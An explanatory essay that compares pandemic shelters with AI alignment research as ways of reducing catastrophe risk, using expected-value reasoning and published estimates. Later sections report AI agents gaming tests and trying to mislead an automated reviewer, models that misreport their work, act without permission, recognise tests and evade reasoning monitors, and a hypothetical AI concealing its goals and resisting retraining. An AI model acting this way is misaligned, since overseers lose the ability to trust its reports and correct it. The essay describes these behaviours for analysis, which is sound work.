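# Choosing between reliable partial benefits and uncertain high-stakes interventions

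## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Donors, foundations and governments that want to reduce the danger of a very large catastrophe have to compare projects that differ in how likely they are to work and how much they would achieve. A pandemic shelter will probably work as designed, but it addresses only part of the danger. Research into the safety of artificial intelligence may fail, but would remove a larger danger if it succeeded. Comparing such projects is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It matters in practice to people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to put their money and working time where they will do the most good.

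A shelter, also called a refuge or bunker, is a protected place, stocked and sealed, meant to keep some people alive through a catastrophe. In *Fønix*, Horn (2022) announced a project to research and create one, with a special focus on bioweapons and engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a pathogen that somebody has designed or altered. In its review *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery*, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, says that better shelters might help against only a quite limited set of global catastrophes. Technical alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of its funders fear that a very capable system with other aims could kill humans or take away their control over their own future.

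Some supporters of shelters argue that a shelter is the safer use of money. They say it is quite certain to protect people against a biological catastrophe, while nobody can be certain that a given approach to AI safety will make AI safe. They add that a well-funded shelter depends less on other people's decisions than a campaign for AI legislation, which achieves nothing unless a government agrees. Sceptics reply that a pandemic is very unlikely to kill everyone. Some of them add that if disease did wipe out humanity, another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable, whereas an AI that had wiped out humanity might well keep any successor from taking charge.

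Both sides could be right about their facts. A shelter can be certain to work but very unlikely to make a difference, so whether it is a safe purchase depends on which risk the donor wants to avoid.

### Outcomes, probabilities and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An outcome is a way things can turn out that matters in itself. The walker may end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands. The outcome depends on what the walker does and on the state of the world, meaning the facts outside the walker's control, which here are whether or not it rains.

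A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. For a coin toss, it can represent an objective chance. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from, so the probability of one has to express how confident somebody is that it will happen, or how confident the evidence entitles them to be. The arithmetic is the same under every interpretation, but a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is a much less firmly grounded estimate than a 50% chance of heads.

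Value is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. It differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but losing 9,000 would hurt the pauper far more. Philosophers and economists usually call this number utility, and most take it to measure what a person prefers. The philosopher John Broome takes it to represent which outcomes are objectively better, which is closer to what a donor trying to do good needs.

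The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker assigns a value of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 10 to staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, so its expected value is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice by this measure.

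If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the values. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act is worth more. So even if everyone agrees that a partly saved world is better than a lost one and worse than an intact one, they cannot compare a shelter with anything else until they say how much better and how much worse.

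### Risk, ambiguity and catastrophe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common uses of the word "risk". It can refer to an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer), to the event's cause (smoking), or to its probability (a smoker runs a risk of about 50% that a smoking-related disease will shorten their life). Many risk analysts use it to mean the probability multiplied by the severity, so that a 1% chance of an accident that kills 200 people is a risk of two expected deaths. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the person deciding knows the relevant probabilities.

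Writers on catastrophe mostly use "risk" to mean a probability, as in "extinction risk". Risk aversion, by contrast, is an attitude. For example, a person who takes a sure £50 over an even chance of £110 or nothing gives up £5 on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

Ambiguity means not knowing the probabilities themselves, so that one can give only a range, as when a forecaster puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Ambiguity does not always affect the choice. With the first set of umbrella values, leaving the umbrella at home is worth between 6 and 9 over that range, and taking it is worth 5, so the walker can leave it without knowing more. If the forecast ran from 0.4 to 0.7, leaving it would be worth between 3 and 6, and expected value would no longer give one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins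 and similar textbook devices have known probabilities. Putting a single figure on a real danger is therefore a simplification.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could contain. A loss is permanent if no later effort can reverse it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if societies recovered. Human extinction counts under this definition whatever evolves afterwards. A sceptic who expects a successor species can accept the label and still rate the outcome as better than the worst possible.

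*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of protection against such events. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it before it reaches a global scale, and resilience keeps humanity from extinction even after a global catastrophe. In a house, keeping petrol out of the kitchen is prevention, a fire extinguisher is response, and a protected staircase for escape is resilience. Alignment research is prevention because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and a pandemic shelter is resilience because it lowers the damage if one happens.

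Safety engineers have a general reason to prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it: safeguards can fail in ways nobody foresaw. A factory that keeps flammable materials and installs extinguishers can still have a fire that replacing those materials would have made impossible. This reasoning favours alignment research, which aims to remove the danger, over a shelter, which leaves the pathogen in the world. But engineers also learned from the Titanic that better early barriers help little if people then neglect the later ones, in that case the lifeboats. The preference for removing hazards is a useful rule of thumb, but a donor can't use it to work out how much to spend on prevention and how much on later safeguards.

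### An example with stipulated numbers

A simple case makes the comparison exact. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and the options equal in expected value, not to estimate any real danger or project.

The world is worth 100 if no catastrophe occurs and 0 if one does. An engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring and an AI catastrophe 10%. The two never occur together, which leaves 88% for neither. For the same money, a donor can buy one of three things:

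- a sure gain, which adds 1 to the value of the world in every case (one might think of a medical treatment that makes people better off now, whatever happens later);
- a shelter, which is certain to save half the value of the world, 50, if the pandemic comes;
- an alignment programme, which has a 10% chance of removing the AI danger completely and otherwise does nothing.

The AI catastrophe divides into two cases, one in which the alignment programme would have failed (nine out of ten) and one in which it would have succeeded (one out of ten). That gives four states of the world.

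| State of the world | Probability | No donation | Sure gain | Shelter | Alignment programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 88% | 100 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| AI catastrophe, programme would fail | 9% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI catastrophe, programme would succeed | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| **Expected value** | | **88** | **89** | **89** | **89** |

With no donation, the expected value is 0.88 × 100 = 88. The sure gain adds 1 to every row, which raises the expected value to 89. The shelter adds 50 in the pandemic row, which raises it by 0.02 × 50 = 1. The alignment programme adds 100 in the last row, which raises it by 0.01 × 100 = 1. A donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer any of the three, so a donor who does prefer one must have some other reason, which the case makes easier to identify.

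The 1% figure in the last row assumes that the programme's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the AI catastrophe was coming. This may not hold, because researchers might be most likely to succeed when the problem is easy, and developers might have solved an easy problem anyway. The figure should then be lower. Shelters have a similar weakness, since the pathogen most capable of killing everyone outside may also be the hardest to keep out. The example sets both complications aside.

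### Three meanings of "certain"

In the example, the benefit of each catastrophe project is the chance that the danger arises, times the chance that the project works if the danger arises, times the value the project then saves.

- Shelter: 0.02 × 1 × 50 = 1
- Alignment programme: 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1

When supporters call the shelter certain, they are describing the middle number, the chance that it works when somebody needs it. The shelter always does, while the alignment programme fails nine times in ten. This difference matters, since a shelter that failed half the time would be worth half as much. But reliability is one of three factors, and a low figure for another can offset it. For example, a spare tyre that never fails is worth owning, but it isn't needed on most journeys.

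A donor may instead want to be certain that the money makes a difference. To find the chance of that, the donor multiplies the first two numbers. The shelter makes a difference in 2% of cases, because in the other 98% the pandemic never comes. The alignment programme succeeds in 10% of cases, but in nine-tenths of those there was no AI catastrophe to avert, so it makes a difference in 1%. Although the shelter always works and the programme fails in 90% of cases, their chances of making a difference are only one percentage point apart. The ranking can easily reverse. If the programme had a 30% chance of success, it would make a difference in 3% of cases, more often than the shelter, while remaining far less reliable.

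This matters because the intuition in favour of the safe choice comes from a different kind of case. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* asks readers to choose between a 99% chance of saving 10 lives and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The long shot has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9. Many people will still hesitate, because whoever takes it will almost certainly save nobody and leave 10 people to die whom they could almost certainly have saved. In the running example, that reasoning supports the sure gain but gives very little support to the shelter, whose buyer will also almost certainly save nobody.

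A defender of the shelter can reply that lowering a danger may be an achievement even if the danger never materialises, just as a family with a smoke alarm is safer tonight although there will be no fire. Rethink Priorities raises the same issue about existential risk projects in general, which might be valuable only when they avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred, or whenever they lower its probability. If greater protection counts as a difference in its own right, the shelter is certain to make a difference and the alignment programme makes one in 10% of cases. The drawback is that the donor then claims success even in the 98% of cases in which nobody's life went any better. That would probably not satisfy someone who wanted to be sure of actually helping people.

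Third, a donor may want to know the probabilities. The running example stipulates them, but in practice the three numbers in each product come from very different sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat a technical component's failure rate as known if the component has a long, well-documented history of use. It contrasts this with experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need continual revision. A shelter's air filters may have a known failure rate, but the probability of an extinction-level engineered pandemic is not known in this way, and the shelter's expected value depends on it just as directly. If that probability is 1% instead of 2%, the shelter adds 0.5 instead of 1, even though the filters work just as well.

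Rethink Priorities distinguishes the wish to make a difference, the dislike of unknown probabilities, and a concern with the worst ways the world could turn out. This last concern need not favor the more certain option. If 900 lives were at stake in the long shot instead of 1,200, its expected value would be 9, below the safer option's 9.9. Someone might still choose the long shot out of caution, because the death of 900 people is so much worse than the death of 10. "I prefer the shelter because I am cautious" is therefore an incomplete reason until the speaker says whether the worry is about a terrible world, a wasted donation, or a probability that nobody really knows.

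The shelter may still have some advantage because fewer of its key numbers are poorly known. Engineers can partly test whether it would work, so its main unknown is the probability of the pandemic. For the alignment programme, both the danger and the chance of success are poorly known. Yet one very wide range can leave a donor more uncertain than two narrow ones, and the range for the pandemic's probability might be very wide.

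## What shelters and alignment research can be relied on to do

In the running example, the shelter always works when the pandemic comes, and the alignment programme succeeds one time in ten. Nobody can look up such figures for a real project, so a donor has to estimate them from the conditions that must all hold for it to help.

A shelter helps only if:

- the catastrophe is of a kind that a sealed building can keep out;
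- people get inside in time;
- the shelter holds out until they can safely leave;
- the survivors can rebuild;
- nobody else would have survived to do so without them.

Alignment research helps only if:

- advanced AI would be dangerous without it;
- nobody would have solved the problem without the extra money;
- the research succeeds;
- developers adopt the results;
- the results hold for systems more capable than those the researchers tested.

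The example's numbers already include these conditions. The 2% is the chance of a pandemic that would leave the world worth 0 without the shelter, so it accounts for both the kind of catastrophe and the absence of other survivors. The assumption that the shelter always works covers people getting in, surviving inside and rebuilding afterwards. If each of those steps had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the shelter would work in only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of such pandemics and would add 0.51 to the expected value of the world instead of 1. Similarly, the alignment programme's 10% chance of success could combine a 40% chance of finding a solution, a 50% chance that developers adopt it and a 50% chance that it still works for later systems.

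A shelter's walls, filters and stores settle only whether it holds out, which is one condition of the five.

### Which catastrophes leave room for a shelter

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) reviewed the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed. He set aside how likely each one was and asked whether people in a refuge would survive it, and whether they could then help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

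| What the catastrophe does | Examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people in refuges too | Runaway AI, alien invasion, some physics accidents | Almost nothing |
| Leaves plenty of people and resources | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing that recovery needs |
| Damages the environment for a very long time | Climate change, supernovae | Little |
| Stops most food production | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear war | Perhaps a secret, defended food store |
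| Breaks up society but leaves scattered survivors | A very severe pandemic or war | Perhaps a well-coordinated group |
| Kills almost everyone outside quickly | A pandemic engineered for extinction, a cobalt bomb | A great deal, if such an event is possible |

The case for a shelter would be very strong if its occupants were the only people left alive, but Beckstead found only two scenarios in which that might happen, and nuclear war isn't one of them. A 1979 US government report estimated that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians in the first 30 days, which would leave tens of millions alive in those two countries alone. A cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread long-lived radioactive material, might in theory kill everyone above ground. But nobody is publicly known to have built one, early analysis suggested that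 the material would not spread evenly enough, and people in shelters might have to wait decades before coming out.

A shelter's main purpose is to protect people from engineered pandemics. Beckstead thought it would be extremely hard for any pandemic to kill everyone except the people in a refuge, because the disease would have to reach every isolated group on Earth. His paper is more than ten years old, and this judgment is the one most likely to be out of date. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that the number of people able to cause a biological catastrophe has grown and seems likely to keep growing. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3% chance, over a century, that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts a figure like that has more reason to want a shelter than Beckstead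 did, though the 3% includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

In the two middle cases, famine and social collapse, a refuge can't help by adding to the world's supplies, because grain stores, livestock and shops would hold far more food than any bunker. Beckstead finds it more plausible that a refuge would help if there were enough food for some people to live but not everyone, and fighting or equal sharing left everybody short. A hidden store might escape both, though he notes that an armed group that seized a grain elevator might too. After a social collapse, a refuge might hold the only group with food, tools and the right skills in one place, while other survivors struggled to find one another.

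### Getting in and holding out

The warning before a nuclear attack may be too short for anyone to reach a shelter. A pandemic would probably give more time, but people would still have to enter before the infection reached them. They would have to leave their jobs and families because of a warning that might be false, and every week they waited for better evidence would raise the chance of carrying the disease in with them.

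A refuge with permanent residents avoids this. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a refuge housing as few as 100 people at all times would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. But somebody must keep recruiting people willing to live apart from the world for years, even when no catastrophe occurs.

How long occupants could stay in a shelter depends mostly on food. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has enough communal bunkers for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food, and that one American company planned a year's reserves. Another advertised shelters for stays of six months to five years. Nuclear submarines, which some writers recommend as ready-made refuges, can remain under water for more than 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) claims that such vessels could supply energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food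 for years, but the crew could stay that long only if the food lasted.

For longer stays, a refuge would need to run without anything from the surface. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) examined what this would take in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*. Occupants could make food by chemical synthesis instead of growing it. An underground refuge would also need to get rid of the heat from people and machines, using networks of pipes or a site in ice or near running groundwater. These proposals look feasible, but a self-sufficient refuge is a much more ambitious project than a stocked basement, so its reliability is harder to know in advance.

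### Rebuilding, and who would survive anyway

A small group might be enough to restart a population. Jason Matheny, an early advocate of refuges, observed that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas, and that the same was true of Polynesia. Hanson doubted, however, that 100 people could restart an economy with even farming, let alone industry. He suggested stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and the tools they find useful. Beckstead replied that if many people also survived outside the refuge, they would include plenty of hunters and farmers.

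Survivors might also never return to an industrial society. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that modern technology grew out of a particular scientific and commercial culture in Europe, and might otherwise never have appeared anywhere. If he is right, a refuge full of engineers could preserve that culture in a way that isolated hunter-gatherers could not, though the engineers' great-grandchildren might still lose it.

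The hardest condition for a new shelter to meet is that nobody else would have survived. People might already survive in existing bunkers and submarines, or among the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples who avoid outsiders and don't depend on modern technology. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* adds that islands are so numerous and their conditions so varied that at least one is more likely to give protection. This supports preparing islands, but it also means that one more bunker adds less.

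Suppose ten groups outside a shelter each have a 20% chance of surviving a given pandemic. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A shelter that never failed would make the difference between some people surviving and no one surviving in the other 11% of cases. If the groups instead all survive or all die together, the chance that any survive is only 20%, and the same shelter would make that difference in 80% of cases. A shelter's value therefore depends heavily on how closely the fates of people outside it are linked, which testing the shelter can't reveal.

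Supporters of shelters can fairly say that these refuges are accidental. Submarine crews return to port. Isolated peoples have little resistance to diseases common elsewhere, so only distance protects them. Even so, Beckstead judged it "very doubtful" that people in refuges would be sole survivors and "somewhat doubtful" that they would be crucial to recovery after a famine or collapse. He conjectured, without making the full case, that ordinary work on biological and nuclear security, or on food supplies after a disaster, would do more.

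### What shelters cost, and why a government might pay

An early estimate put the cost of a purpose-built bunker at $100 million to $300 million. Later, a team specified an "ultimate bunker", and one of the people planning shelters used the costs of comparable projects to estimate its price at $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. The top figure is a hundred times the bottom one, so a donor could agree with a shelter's supporters about every probability and still not know whether it was good value.

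Some remote islands already have research stations that could be stocked and adapted as refuges, at a tiny fraction of the cost of proposed refuges on the Moon or Mars. But even supporters of island refuges expect them to help in only a narrow range of catastrophes, probably less than 1% of the possible ones.

More recent proposals would use ordinary rooms or tents instead of large bunkers, with filtered air kept slightly above outside pressure so that any leak blows outward. These shelters could protect many more people for the same money, and people who can shelter at home have less trouble getting in on time. However, they rely on electricity and supplies that a severe pandemic might interrupt.

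Governments usually decide whether to fund protection against catastrophes by cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's cost with what citizens would pay for its benefits. Shulman and Thornley argue that many protective measures, including AI safety research, pass this test even if one counts only the benefits to Americans alive today. Refuges do badly because they would save at most a small portion of the present population in a real catastrophe, so they make the ordinary citizen almost no safer. Their benefit goes to the people who could live afterwards if a few survivors helped humanity recover. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods".

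They think governments should fund refuges anyway if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. As a precedent, the US Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do when it assessed a rule on disabled access. If 330 million Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The highest estimate for the ultimate bunker is about $1 billion a year over 20 years.

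This is a good argument that a government may buy a refuge without imposing an unpopular philosophy on its voters, but it doesn't show that the refuge would work. Shulman and Thornley assume that refuges would significantly reduce existential risk. They refer readers to Beckstead for more detail, but Beckstead doubted that refuges would have this effect.

### Why a shelter does little against a hostile AI system

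A shelter protects its occupants if they stay sealed in until the danger passes. A pathogen cannot plan, and it may die out once it runs short of people to infect.

An AI system that had taken control from humans might keep it forever, so people in a shelter might never be able to leave safely. It could also search for them, cut off their supplies or wait for them to come out. Beckstead grouped runaway AI with alien invasion because a force able to defeat the rest of humanity would probably have little trouble with a bunker. The running example therefore gives the shelter no value in either of its AI rows.

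A donor choosing between shelters and alignment research is mostly choosing which danger to reduce, though the dangers overlap. Someone might use an AI system to help cause a pandemic, and a shelter could then protect people as it would in any other outbreak. Alignment research wouldn't necessarily prevent that pandemic, because a system that reliably does what its user intends can still have a user who intends harm. But a shelter is close to useless against the danger that most concerns funders of alignment research, which is an AI system pursuing aims of its own, and alignment research does nothing about a pandemic that has no connection with AI.

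### Whether the AI danger is real, and whether more money matters

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. This is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power at 5%. Shulman and Thornley report both figures and place their own estimate closer to Ord's.

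The mechanism behind these numbers is easier to examine. Developers train a system by rewarding the outputs they want, but several different goals can earn the same reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in its original place. This is harmless in a game, where researchers can retrain the model, but it could be dangerous in a system capable enough to resist retraining. The experiment shows that developers can train a system to pursue the wrong goal without noticing, but we can't infer from it how often a far more capable system would have a dangerous goal.

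It is harder to say whether a donor's money changes anything, because developers have commercial reasons to fix some failures themselves. Customers don't want a model that lies about the work it has done, for example. Donations probably add more to what developers would do anyway when they fund work on problems that nobody can yet measure and no customer has complained about, but research on those problems is also the least likely to succeed.

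### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

The best recent evidence that alignment research can succeed comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study at the AI company Anthropic. The study covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

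The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the gap. For each failure, the researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results), so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

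Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for follow-up kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all comparisons they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

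For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the humans had ideas. But the humans couldn't test and revise their methods, while the agents made around 150 attempts and kept the highest score. Picking the highest of that many scores would raise the result through luck alone. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

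The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, it built training data to resemble the tests or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, they note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low figure gives only limited reassurance about more capable agents.

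In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on the researchers' measure, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to what alignment research will eventually need, which is a way for a less capable overseer to correct a more capable system. But the two models differed only slightly in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities, and the final score came from the same kind of simulated audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results.

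The research succeeds quickly on failures that somebody can already measure. It is also cheap, at roughly $4 an hour for an agent against $150 for a human researcher. This should raise a donor's estimate of the chance of further progress on such problems. But it may also lower the value of donating to work on them, because companies can now afford to do it themselves.

### Whether developers would use it

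A solution to the alignment problem can prevent harm only if developers use it in the systems they release. Shulman and Thornley expect commercial and international competition to push some of them to cut corners. They add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, so one careless company could cause the harm that several others took care to avoid.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, at some cost to itself, because of problems found in safety tests. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short in tests of whether it followed human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and continued with tasks without asking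 the user's permission.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." If alignment makes a product less useful, OpenAI will face the same choice with each release, and competitors may choose differently. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough for it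 to continue.

By November OpenAI had a successor ready, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last public model in the series. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it anyway, so a standard strict enough to stop one model still allowed another with a known fault in its honesty.

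### Why good results today may not carry over

A more basic problem in the same safety report is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of trouble. A test is only informative if the system behaves in it as it would elsewhere.

Shulman and Thornley explain why this could get worse as systems improve. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and conceal the goal until it could no longer be stopped. Passing a test would then be weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned system passes the tests 90% of the time. If a misaligned system passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability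 of alignment from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If the misaligned system can recognise the tests and passes 85% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%.

Even without concealment, a method that works on current failures may miss future ones. Chen and colleagues list failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, so their agents have nothing to improve against. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo. Some failures might appear only when a system works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

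All of these raise the question of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this as a research area in its own right, called "scalable oversight". Chen and colleagues chose failures with ready-made tests partly to avoid this problem, because an automated researcher's mistakes could pass unnoticed where success depends on human judgment.

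Outside scrutiny may improve the evidence about current models. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards. Outside evaluators can reduce the risk that a company judges its own work too generously. But they face the same difficulty as the company's staff if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and they can't examine systems that don't exist yet.

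## Comparing the two by expected value

Once a donor has estimated each project's chance of helping and how much it would save, they need a rule for combining the estimates. The usual rule is to fund whatever adds the most expected value for the money.

### Why many people use this rule

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility if their preferences meet four conditions:

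- completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: if A is better than B, a gamble that gives A or some third thing is better than a gamble that gives B or the same third thing at the same odds.

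Independence matters most for the choice between the shelter and the alignment programme. In the running example, there is no catastrophe in 88% of cases, and in another 9% an AI catastrophe comes and the programme would fail. The world is equally good under either project in these 97% of cases, so under Independence the donor should ignore them. In the remaining 3%, the shelter has a two-in-three chance of saving 50 and the programme has a one-in-three chance of saving 100.

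These have the same expected value, but the four conditions don't require the donor to treat them as equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is whatever number fits a person's choices between gambles. A donor who dislikes risk might give the half-saved world a utility of 70 and the intact one 100. The shelter then has the higher expected utility, at 2/3 × 70 ≈ 47 against 33, and the donor still meets every condition. The theorem supports the rule most donors have in mind only if one adds that utility should rise in proportion to the good done.

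Another argument for choosing by expected value is that average results tend to approach the expected value over many independent bets, so always taking the option with the higher expected value will probably do more good in the long run. But the number of bets needed can be very large. Consider the earlier choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 lives and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. If a donor faces this choice 1,000 times, always taking the long shot has only about a two in three chance of saving more lives in total. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance rises to about 96%.

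The argument also assumes that the bets are independent. Fifty grants to alignment projects are not, because none of them averts a catastrophe if advanced AI turns out to be safe anyway. Human extinction would also end the series of bets before the results could average out. A donor can reply that other people make thousands of grants against other dangers, and that the group does best if everyone follows the rule. This is reasonable where the dangers are unrelated, but it requires the donor to care about the group's total rather than the results of their own grants.

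### Risk removed per dollar

To compare projects with different costs, funders often work out how much catastrophe risk each one removes for a given sum:

basis points per billion dollars = 10,000 × P × S / C

Here P is the chance of the catastrophe while the project operates, S is the share of the expected loss that the project prevents, and C is the project's cost in billions of dollars. The 10,000 converts a probability into basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

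Suppose the shelter and the alignment programme in the running example cost $10 billion each. The shelter would save half the world's value in a pandemic with a 2% chance of happening, so its score is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 / 10 = 10. The alignment programme has a 10% chance of removing a 10% danger, so its score is 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 / 10 = 10. Doubling the cost of either project would halve its score.

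### An estimate for a bunker

One estimate in these units uses the cost range for the "ultimate bunker", $200 million to $20 billion. It starts from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, put the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction between 2023 and 2100 at 0.01%. That is about 0.0027% for the twenty years the bunker would operate. If the bunker halved this risk, it would remove 0.1345 basis points.

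The author then averaged over the possible costs to get an effective cost of $398 million, which gives 0.1345 / 0.398 = 0.338 basis points per billion dollars.

The effective cost is low, even though the range reaches $20 billion, because the author averaged the number of bunkers a billion dollars would buy. Suppose a bunker is equally likely to cost $0.2 billion or $20 billion. A billion dollars then buys either five bunkers or a twentieth of one, an average of about 2.5, which implies a cost of $0.4 billion per bunker. But a twentieth of a bunker protects no one. If two donors each finish a bunker, one at the low price and one at the high price, they spend $20.2 billion in total, or about $10 billion per bunker. At that cost, the estimate falls by a factor of 25, to roughly 0.013 basis points per billion dollars. The higher estimate applies only to a donor who can find out the cost early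 and abandon the project if it is high.

The author thought even the original figure was far too high, for reasons unrelated to cost. The same superforecasters had also estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and the author believed they had overstated it by a factor of a million, so they had probably overstated the biological risk too. This is weak evidence, because it relies on the author's own nuclear estimate being right, and because a pathogen designed to spread could reach places that a war would not.

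The other reason was the possibility of a successor species. The author assumed that a species as capable as humans of shaping the future would take 132 million years on average to evolve, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. If only that outcome counted as a real loss, the bunker's value would fall by a factor of about 2,000. But the 132 million years is double the time since the last mass extinction, which is a single case, and humans could observe it only because a species like them evolved afterwards. The calculation also leaves out the eight billion people who would die.

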